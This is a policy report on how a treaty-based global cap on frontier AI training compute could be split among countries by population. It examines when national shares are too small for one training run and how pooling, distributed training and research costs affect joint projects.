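# Pooling national compute shares for frontier AI training: when shares are too small to use alone, and how joint projects could divide control and benefits

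## National compute shares and the problem of size

Developers make AI systems such as chatbots through training, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Since 2023, several authors have proposed that governments limit this computation by treaty, mostly because they fear what systems far more capable than today's might do. Under such a limit, governments would also need to settle who may use the computation that remains legal. One option is to give each country a share in proportion to its population. No such regime exists. If governments created one, many shares might be too small to train even one leading model, and the countries holding them would have to decide whether to combine them in joint projects.

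### Training, chips and weights

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. A training program sets the weights, rather than programmers choosing them. It starts with arbitrary values, runs a batch of text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this batch after batch, using more data than any person could read.

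Each of those shifts takes a great many multiplications and additions. One such operation is a FLOP (from "floating-point operation"), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. These totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by twenty-four zeros.

Specialised chips do the arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after one of Nvidia's Hopper chips. A chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two.

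An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision 8-bit arithmetic that suits AI. Sixteen H100s running at half that rate would need about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They would need roughly a thousand years for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for the largest training run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4.

Running a finished model is called inference. Each answer takes very little computation compared with training, although the total is large when hundreds of millions of people use the model. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them to other suitable chips, run the model there and alter it. Someone without the weights can still use the model over the internet for as long as the holder allows it. So a country can use AI widely every day without ever having trained a leading model, and a limit on training does not by itself end that use. For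 this reason, Scher and colleagues do not restrict inference on existing models. But they warn that once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls on training come too late. Governments would then have to police inference as well, which would be much more intrusive.

### A global cap and an equal share of it

A global cap is an agreed limit on the total computation the world may use for frontier training in a period, such as a year. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at or near the best capability of its time, so smaller runs and all inference fall outside the limit. Some authority would have to set the total, count the FLOP in each run and subtract them from what remains for the period. In the literature, "compute cap" often means a ceiling on the size of any single run, with no limit on the number of smaller runs. Only a cap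 on the total gives countries a quantity to divide, because each country's run leaves less for the others.

An allowance is a country's part of the cap. Under an equal per-capita rule, each country's share of the cap equals its share of the world's population. Nigeria, with close to 3 percent of the world's people, would receive close to 3 percent of the permitted FLOP. The United States would receive about 4 percent, and India and China 17 or 18 percent each. A government would presumably hold the allowance for its residents and could use it directly or license it to a company or university. The size of the allowance does not depend on wealth, electricity supply, or whether anyone in the country has trained a large model.

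### What the existing proposals limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty under which states would prohibit the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. A yearly conference in Geneva would review the upper threshold. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, expects both thresholds to come down over time, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation (Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year). The draft gives no country a quota and does not limit how many systems a country may train below the upper threshold. It obliges states to collaborate in good faith so that the benefits of safe AI reach the whole world, but gives no formula for sharing them.

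Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which the same chip performs many times faster. The difference hardly matters for a ceiling meant as a rough proxy for danger, but it would matter a lot for a quota that countries trade or quarrel over. A per-capita regime based on the draft would need a rule for converting one kind of operation into another.

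The policy paper accompanying the treaty draft, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), proposes a joint project with the right to exceed the ceiling, which the draft itself does not include. Only this project, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train above 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Companies could still work between the two thresholds if they first gave regulators positive evidence that their systems were safe. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a body that its member states support collectively and whose benefits are shared equitably among the signatories.

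MAGIC resembles a pool, meaning a group of countries that combine their allowances, and usually money or chips, in a joint project. But MAGIC trains alone because its proponents want nobody else to build such systems, and Miotti does not ask members to contribute shares of permitted computation. One objection to the exemption is that if nobody knows how to build these systems safely, an international staff does not know either. The policy paper's reply is that MAGIC would go ahead only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety, so the exemption would not permit training before then.

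Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California reach the same number by similar reasoning. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. This limit fits the lower threshold because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the arrangement.

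The main text of the MIRI agreement sets no national shares. To encourage other countries to join, it offers them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It mentions a joint project only briefly, listing a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades from now.

Other proposals set different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists 10^24 FLOP for a plan by Trager and others and 10^25 FLOP for one by the campaign group PauseAI. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set a strict limit on training computation, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The other four deal with verification and don't specify a number.

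The thousandfold difference between these limits determines whether there is any frontier training to share. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would leave none. Scher and colleagues estimate that even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took four to five times that much compute, and that Grok 4 took about five hundred times the limit. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow every training run known to Epoch AI.

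Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) does propose a limit on total computation for high-stakes training runs, drawing on the European Union's emissions trading system. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes and set the cap for a given period. Developers would need permits, measured in units of computation, and could trade them. The permits would be risk-weighted, so the number a developer needs per unit of computation would depend on how independent evaluators assess its safeguards.

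With hypothetical multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5, a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP if it did well in the evaluation and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP if it did badly. If most developers earned multipliers below one, the world's actual training computation would exceed the nominal cap. Christoph reports that emissions under the European scheme have fallen by roughly 47 percent since 2005, but concedes that regulators issued too many permits at first and that prices crashed. Christoph also acknowledges the risk that developers would split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold.

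Countries hold no permits under this scheme either, because the permits belong to developers. Poorer countries would benefit through the auction revenue, which could pay for audit capacity, evaluation facilities and safety work in places that lack them. A small country would get some money and expertise, but no claim on the computation.

Neither Miotti's two texts, the main text of the MIRI agreement, nor Christoph's article allocates computation by population. A per-capita regime would have to combine Christoph's limit on total computation with national shares of its own.

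A treaty that allows pooling would have to be careful about keeping a ceiling on single training runs. Under such a ceiling, ten countries training a model together face the same limit as one country training alone, so combining their shares doesn't allow a larger run. Pooling makes sense only if the limit applies to total compute use, or if the treaty exempts joint projects from the ceiling, as Miotti proposes for MAGIC.

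### Where the chips are

At the beginning of 2026, the United States had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, roughly eleven times Europe's total of about 123,000, according to *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026). Counting confirmed and likely projects, they expect the United States to have at least 19.4 million by 2030 and Europe around 3.2 million, a ratio of six to one.

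The American figure cannot be the country's whole stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. The RAND study evidently counts something narrower, and the ratio between its two numbers is probably a better guide than either number alone.

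Newer estimates use customs records to cover the whole world. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share seems to be growing. It was 78 percent of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 percent by number, so its chips are much weaker on average.

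Countries other than the United States and China hold the remaining 18 percent or so of AI computing capacity. This group includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as all of Africa, Latin America and South Asia, and it contains nearly four fifths of the world's people. Per person, the United States has roughly 75 times as much AI computing capacity as the group's average. The poorest regions must be well below that average, because much of the 18 percent is likely to be in rich countries, but the global totals do not show how far below.

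Governments do not own most of these machines either. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers use many of the largest systems remotely through cloud services, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Even the leading developers mostly rent their computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. Colossus 1 alone has more than twice the capacity that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count in all of Europe.

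### A permission and a machine

An allowance gives a country permission to compute but does not supply the chips. Under an equal per-capita rule, India would hold nearly a fifth of the world's allowance for frontier training, while all the countries outside the United States and China combined currently have about the same share of the hardware. A populous poor country might therefore have a large allowance but almost no hardware to use it on.

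The United States, by contrast, would have most of the AI chips but permission to do only about 4 percent of the frontier training. It could still use its chips for inference and smaller training runs, which the cap does not cover. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 for all their work, including inference. But American companies would need permission from others to continue training at the frontier as they do today.

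To use its compute allowance to train a model, a country must buy or rent chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $3 billion, not including the building and power supply. Money may not be enough, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited the number exported to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it, but a later government could introduce a similar rule. If a treaty grants allowances but leaves export controls unchanged, some countries could be prevented from using their allowances by another country's controls. Renting avoids the construction, but the chips, and perhaps the trained model's weights, would then be in another country's territory.

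Even a country with the chips, the money and the staff may have too small an allowance to train a frontier model. The minimum run is the smallest amount of computation that yields a frontier model at a given time. If, purely for illustration, the global cap allowed twenty minimum runs a year, each would use 5 percent of it. Nigeria's yearly allowance would then cover a little over half of one run, and even the American allowance only about four fifths.

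It is unclear what a government can do with a compute share that covers only a little over half of a training run. Carbon permits do not have this problem, because a factory with a permit for one tonne can emit one tonne.

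## What cannot be divided: the run, the site or the research programme

People who call training indivisible mean at least three different things. Some mean the run, because a frontier model takes one large computation, and two half-size computations do not add up to it the way tonnes of carbon would. Others mean the site, since the chips working on a run have usually been in one place. Others mean the research programme, because a developer goes through many experiments and failed attempts before the run that produces the model. Countries that pool their allowances can do a larger run, but pooling does not give them a fast network between their data centres or a research staff.

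### Two half-size runs

Suppose two countries each have permission for half a minimum run and each trains a model alone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token of text, a token being a word or part of one. Developers usually make the best use of a larger compute budget by increasing weights and tokens roughly in proportion. With half the budget, each country would therefore build a model with about 70 percent as many weights and train it on about 70 percent as much text, because 0.7 × 0.7 is close to a half. Much of each model's training would go to the same basics of language and arithmetic, and neither model would have the capacity of the full-size one.

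The countries could not merge the models afterwards either. Each training run starts from different arbitrary weights, so the weight in a given position ends up serving a different function in each model, and averaging the two sets of weights would probably produce a useless model. The countries could put every question to both models and keep the better answer, but that would help little with problems too hard for both.

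Half the computation may also give less than half the benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each token) improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the gain grew evenly on a logarithmic scale between those two sizes, halving a run would also reduce efficiency by 7 or 8 percent, which is a real loss but small compared with the lost computation.

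A country with only half the compute for a minimum run could still get some value from it. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of progress at which better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, which halves it in seven and a half months. The country could therefore match today's frontier in seven or eight months if it had those methods, which companies often keep secret, but the leaders would have advanced by then. That lag might ruin a company that sells access to its model but hardly matter to a health ministry.

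The computation also does not have to happen all at once. A developer can save the weights and continue from them months later. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov infers from published training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably both extending earlier runs in this way. A country could do half of a run under this year's allowance and half under next year's, if the treaty let it. Two countries could also take turns, with the second continuing from the first one's weights. But the second country would then hold everything the first had made, so the two would effectively have a joint project. It matters little who supplies the computation or when, as long as all of it goes into the same set of weights.

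### How large a frontier run is now

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The figure covers both pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which teaches it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

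Developers usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to guess. Their guesses for Claude have mostly been too high, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware behind them to the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s.

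But "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov still thinks the company's largest models took more. The table shows his guesses, Kaplan's statement and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The last column gives the calculated number of H100s needed to finish each run in 100 days at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, which Nesov assumes for the two models in his rows, the number would be about twice as high.

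| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Source | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Kaplan | under 12,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | about 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess, in backslashN | 35,000 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate | 58,000 |
| Anthropic's next larger model, expected to start training in January 2027 | about 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess, in backslashN | 174,000 |

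The choice between these numbers would matter a great deal to a country with a small share. A global cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year would allow twenty runs of 10^26, but only four the size of Grok 4's and one of the size Nesov expects next. Kaplan's number is the only one in the table that comes from a developer, and it is an upper bound for most models. Kaplan also doesn't specify the kind of arithmetic, so converting 8-bit into 16-bit operations remains a problem.

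Epoch AI estimates the effect of algorithmic progress by comparing the capabilities of successive frontier models with the computation each one took. This separates the gains due to larger runs from those due to better software. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now reach the same level with 10^26 FLOP. If requirements kept falling threefold a year, a country with an allowance of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could reach that level about two years after Fable 5.0.

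Developers can also improve a model a lot without repeating its pre-training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The later gains came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, and took a fifth as much computation as pre-training the underlying model, as Epoch AI noted in a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind.

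This makes the run look more divisible than it did, because a country with a fifth of an allowance could take someone else's pre-trained model and do only the post-training. It would need a model close to the frontier whose owner allowed others to alter it. Post-training may also not remain a small share of the computation. In the same article, Epoch AI reported that the computation for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and might soon make up most of the total.

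Some training runs can be small because they build on a larger one. In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a trained "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Rules based on FLOP typically count only the student's run. Nesov suspects that at least one Claude model below 10^26 FLOP, Opus 4.8, learned partly from a much larger Anthropic model, Mythos 5. If that is right, a country that used 10^26 FLOP without its own teacher should expect a worse model than Anthropic got with the same amount.

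The authority running a cap would have to decide which runs to count. If it counted only those above 10^26 FLOP, most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall outside the cap. A country could then train close to the frontier without using any of its allowance, so it would have much less reason to pool. McCandlish gives a similar reason for distrusting 10^26 as the sole trigger for regulation, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, IT之家 reports.

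Even with a well-chosen threshold, the minimum run would depend partly on what the largest holders did. A run that uses 5 percent of the cap leads the world only as long as nobody does a much bigger one. If India or China put its whole 17 or 18 percent into a single run, countries with 5 percent might fall well behind, and a few large pools could have the same effect. More efficient methods wouldn't prevent this, since the larger holders would use them too.

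### Why the chips had to stand together

A model of 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes (GB). An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, and training needs memory for much besides the weights. Developers therefore spread the model over several chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times within a single step. They run many copies of the model side by side, each on its own part of the batch. Each copy calculates a change to the weights, and these changes are averaged across all the copies before any copy starts the next step.

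With this method, every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and one broken chip can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulates these failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a chip fails about every three and a half minutes in a cluster of 150,000. If the whole cluster has to stop each time, it does useful work 72 percent of the time, or 18 percent with 2.4 million chips. Software that lets the working chips continue raises these figures to 88 and 40 percent.

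Long distances make the waiting worse. Developers can connect chips inside a data centre with extremely fast links, but two data centres in different countries usually have to rely on slower long-distance fibre. If they exchange 200 GB after every step, both may spend most of their time waiting.

### Training at several sites

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way around this, which they named DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. Its roots lie in federated learning, in which phones or other devices improve a shared model without sending their owners' data to a central server, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) recounts. With several data centres in place of the phones, the procedure is as follows:

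1. Every site receives an identical copy of the weights and its own portion of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps, where H might be 24 or 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference to a coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared weights.
5. The sites receive the updated weights and begin again.

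Let θ stand for the shared weights at the start of a round, and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights at the M sites after H steps. The coordinator computes

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)].

If it then subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the plain average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, so that each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Averaging works here because the sites start every round from the same weights and have only H steps to diverge, unlike two models from separate runs, for which averaging fails.

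The next table shows the traffic for a model of 100 billion weights, trained for 100,000 steps of ten seconds each over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Each site sends its 200 GB and waits for the 200 GB that come back, doing no other work until the exchange is finished.

| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in the run | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data that each site sends in total | 20,000 terabytes | 40 terabytes |
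| Average sending rate | 160 gigabits a second | 0.32 gigabits a second |
| Time spent waiting | 76 percent | 0.6 percent |

If the sites exchanged data every 500 steps, they would spend only about 6 percent of the time waiting, even over a line of 10 gigabits a second. But the data would still travel in bursts of 200 GB. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments, sends them at different times, and lets the sites keep training during the transfers. In Google's 2026 experiments, the sites exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step. For the 100-billion-weight model, that would mean a steady flow of about 8 GB per step, or about 7 gigabits a second.

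Less frequent exchanges make the model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* explains that the longer the sites train alone, the further their copies drift apart, and the less their average resembles the update that closely connected chips would have made. A designer can raise H, the number of training steps between exchanges, to suit a slow network, but the model will then be worse or need more computation to train.

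At small scale, splitting a training run across separate groups of chips can cause almost no loss in model quality. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once conventionally and once with eight separate groups of chips. The conventional model averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, while the distributed model averaged 69.8 and 58.8. Models of 2 and 9 billion weights, which the team trained on less text, also did about as well either way. The results held up when the team simulated constant breakdowns. At the failure rate of a system with 1.2 million chips, the eight groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the best single-cluster method.

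These experiments were far below frontier scale. Training five billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a three-thousandth of 10^26. The team used thousands of real chips and only simulated larger numbers. The sites also exchanged each fragment every 24 steps, so the results do not show that a developer could wait 500 steps without loss. In the team's experience, the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. That is encouraging, but a treaty project should not assume the trend will continue for another three and a half orders of magnitude of compute.

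Other results from the same work would matter to a pool whose members own different equipment. In one experiment the groups used two kinds of Google's TPU chips, and the slowest group trailed the fastest by 18 percent even before the team added further variation. When all eight groups had to wait for one another, they did useful work 84 percent of the time. When the coordinator went ahead with whichever groups had reported after a short grace period, no group had to wait, and the model was about equally good. Without the grace period the model was clearly worse, averaging 25.7 on the image tests instead of about 37.

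In another experiment, the team started with four groups and let up to twelve more join intermittently, as if data centres were lending their spare capacity at night. Training took 38 percent less time, but the total computation stayed the same. A pool with members in several time zones could try something similar, though it would not use any less of its compute allowance.

If distributing a run did require extra computation, a small pool might not have enough. Suppose that a minimum run takes 5 percent of the cap and the members' allowances add up to 5.1 percent. An overhead of 3 percent would raise the requirement to 5.15 percent, so the pool could finish the run at a single site but not across several. To distribute it, the members would need either some spare allowance or one more partner. They would also have to accept that every site holds a complete copy of the weights.

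### What distribution does for a pool

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele studied these methods as a way for Europe to train frontier models, and their findings carry over fairly well to a pool of countries. They identify electricity, chips and politics as the three bottlenecks. Distributed training considerably eases the electricity bottleneck. Utilities are more willing to promise power to several smaller sites than to one that needs several gigawatts, and the smaller sites can apply through different national queues at the same time. Data centres that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power may free up further capacity.

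Using several sites has a political advantage because more countries can share the benefits of hosting. A single data centre brings jobs, investment and physical control to one member, and the others may not want to pay for it. The authors think that countries outside the European Union would also find it easier to join a project with several sites. Europe already has an institution to build on, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European governments buy and run supercomputers together. A pool created under a new treaty might have no such body to start from.

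Distributed training lets members combine the chips they already have for one run when each cluster alone would be too small, but it adds no chips. By the calculation above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 12,000 H100s for 100 days, so five sites would need about 2,400 each. That is far less than Europe has in total, so the site is a smaller obstacle than it seemed when the study came out in July 2026, five months before Kaplan's disclosure. For a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five sites would need 35,000 each.

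Some of the remaining work is legal. The study recommends that the European Union clarify how its data protection and sovereignty rules apply to the data that sites exchange during training, and that member states speed up and align their permitting and grid connection procedures. It also calls for a survey of spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre. A pool outside the Union would face the same legal questions without a common legislator to settle them. If one member's law held up the exchange of weights, that member's site would drop out of the training run every few minutes or hours.

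### The cost of a research programme

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

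The final run of any one model must account for very little of this spending. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 12,000 H100s about 100 days, or about 29 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is less than $90 million, under 1 percent of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. A run of the size Nesov guesses for Fable 5.0, in the slower 16-bit arithmetic, would cost about $500 million, or 5 percent. Real runs will cost more, because chips break and seldom sustain half their peak speed, but not enough to make the final run a large share of the total.

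Part of a frontier lab's computing budget goes to inference, which a pool could largely avoid if it didn't sell its model worldwide. Another part goes to research, for which few figures are public. Anthropic has started to publish some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the computation Anthropic used for research and development, and work done by AI systems took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither percentage separates final runs from experiments. A government planning a joint project therefore knows that the research programme will cost more than the final run, perhaps many times more, but it can't calculate the multiple from these figures.

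Researchers need computation because they cannot tell in advance which of their ideas will work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45.

Under this formula, a pool with as many researchers as Anthropic but a tenth of its computation for experiments would progress at about 35 percent of Anthropic's pace, and a pool with a tenth of both would progress at a tenth of the pace. The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt and may well be wrong, but Tadepalli's main conclusion doesn't depend on the formula.

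That conclusion is part of a dispute over why Anthropic has been getting faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That estimate is shaky, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. Tadepalli replies that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its computation for experiments too. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half. Neither side attributes the acceleration to bigger final runs. Both explanations suggest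 that a pool would need very good AI assistants and a lot of computation for experiments, neither of which an allowance provides.

A cap that covers only frontier runs would allow small experiments, but these can mislead. In Davidson's example, a researcher who tried mixture of experts at 10^20 FLOP would see a gain of 10 percent and might drop the idea, although it would quadruple efficiency at 10^25. Tests near full size could exceed the threshold and use up some of a country's allowance. Tadepalli argues that his result favours regulating research computation itself. If governments did so, every country would have to fit both its experiments and the final run into its allowance, and many more countries would fall short.

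Failed runs would count against the allowance, because the authority would subtract the FLOP whether or not the model turned out well. After a hardware fault, a developer can go back to the last saved weights and lose only a few hours, but a bad choice of data or design may spoil the whole run. If that happened to one run in four, a pool would need an average of 1.33 runs' worth of allowance per successful model, and a pool allowed only one run a year would have a one in four chance of ending the year without a successful model.

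The usual count of a training run's computation leaves out some supporting work. Developers use existing models to write training text, and they train separate reward models to judge answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the text took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training, although Epoch AI considers this an extreme case. The EU's AI Act counts such generation as training computation, while the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order did not. A pool that left text generation out of its budget, as the order's rule allowed, could be short of computation under the Act's rule.

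Know-how is easy to share once somebody has it. Ten countries with separate programmes would repeat many of the same experiments, which a joint programme would run once and share with all ten. Established developers are unlikely to share their know-how. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described its purpose as removing information that could help other developers.

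A pool may not need Anthropic's budget if it can accept a lag behind the best models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet GLM-5.3, from one of the six, Z.ai, matched the results that the best closed models had achieved on tests of hacking ability six or seven months earlier. By the calculation above, a country with half a minimum run would have about the same lag. But the Chinese companies have large staffs and years of experience, and a new international project would probably take some time to match them.

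The site is the smallest of a pool's problems if distributed training works at frontier size roughly as it does with 5 billion weights. The run still limits any country whose allowance is too small for one, and pooling allowances directly addresses that. But pooling does not help a country that lacks a research programme. If the cap allowed twenty minimum runs a year, India could do three without using another country's allowance, but it would still need the chips, the researchers and the money for experiments. Nigeria would be short of all these, and its allowance would also fall two fifths short of a single run. A partner with a similar allowance could cover that shortfall, but if the partner were equally poor, the two countries would be allowed to train a frontier model and still be unable to develop one.

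## Testing whether a national share is large enough

A country that wants to train a frontier model alone needs permission for a whole run, enough chips to finish it in a reasonable time and a research programme to support it. A government should test for each separately. The tests below are this report's own arithmetic, based on published population and chip figures, and do not appear in any treaty or published proposal.

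### Permission for one run

Let N be the number of minimum runs that the global cap allows per year, P the world's population and p the population of one country. Under an equal per-capita rule, the country's yearly allowance covers N × p / P runs. It can therefore do at least one run a year if

p ≥ P / N.

*All countries*, a table from the French Institute for Demographic Studies (INED), gives a world population of 8.3 billion for 2026. A country would then need 830 million people if N is 10, 83 million if N is 100 and 8.3 million if N is 1,000. The next table applies this rule to the national populations in Worldometer's *Population by country*. Its last column gives the total number of whole runs countries could do in a year if each used only its own allowance.

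| N | Population needed | Countries with enough | Smallest of them | Their share of the world's people | Runs done without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 830 million | 2 | China | 35% | 2 |
| 20 | 415 million | 2 | China | 35% | 6 |
| 50 | 166 million | 8 | Bangladesh | 53% | 23 |
| 100 | 83 million | 19 | Germany | 68% | 61 |
| 200 | 42 million | 37 | Yemen | 81% | 146 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 million | 102 | Belarus | 97% | 926 |

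If N were 10, India and China would do one run each. Permission for the other eight runs would go unused, because India and China would hold part of it as leftovers and the rest would be split among countries with less than one run each. Even if all its countries pooled their shares, Europe, including Russia, would fall short of one run, as would Latin America and the Caribbean. INED puts their populations at 743 million and 672 million. If N were 1,000, only about 7 percent of the permission would go unused, and pooling would mainly concern small states.

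The result depends on N, not on the absolute size of the cap. A cap of 10^27 FLOP with a minimum run of 10^26 gives the same N as a cap of 10^29 with a minimum run of 10^28, and only India and China qualify in either case. A larger cap helps small countries only if the minimum run grows more slowly than the cap.

A government can also use the formula to work out how large N must be for its country to be allowed one run a year. The United States needs an N of 24, Nigeria 35, the United Kingdom 119, South Korea 161 and Singapore about 1,400. With N at 100, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo would each be allowed more than one run a year, while the United Kingdom, France and South Korea would not. Taiwan, where one company makes almost all of the world's AI chips, would be allowed just over a quarter of a run.

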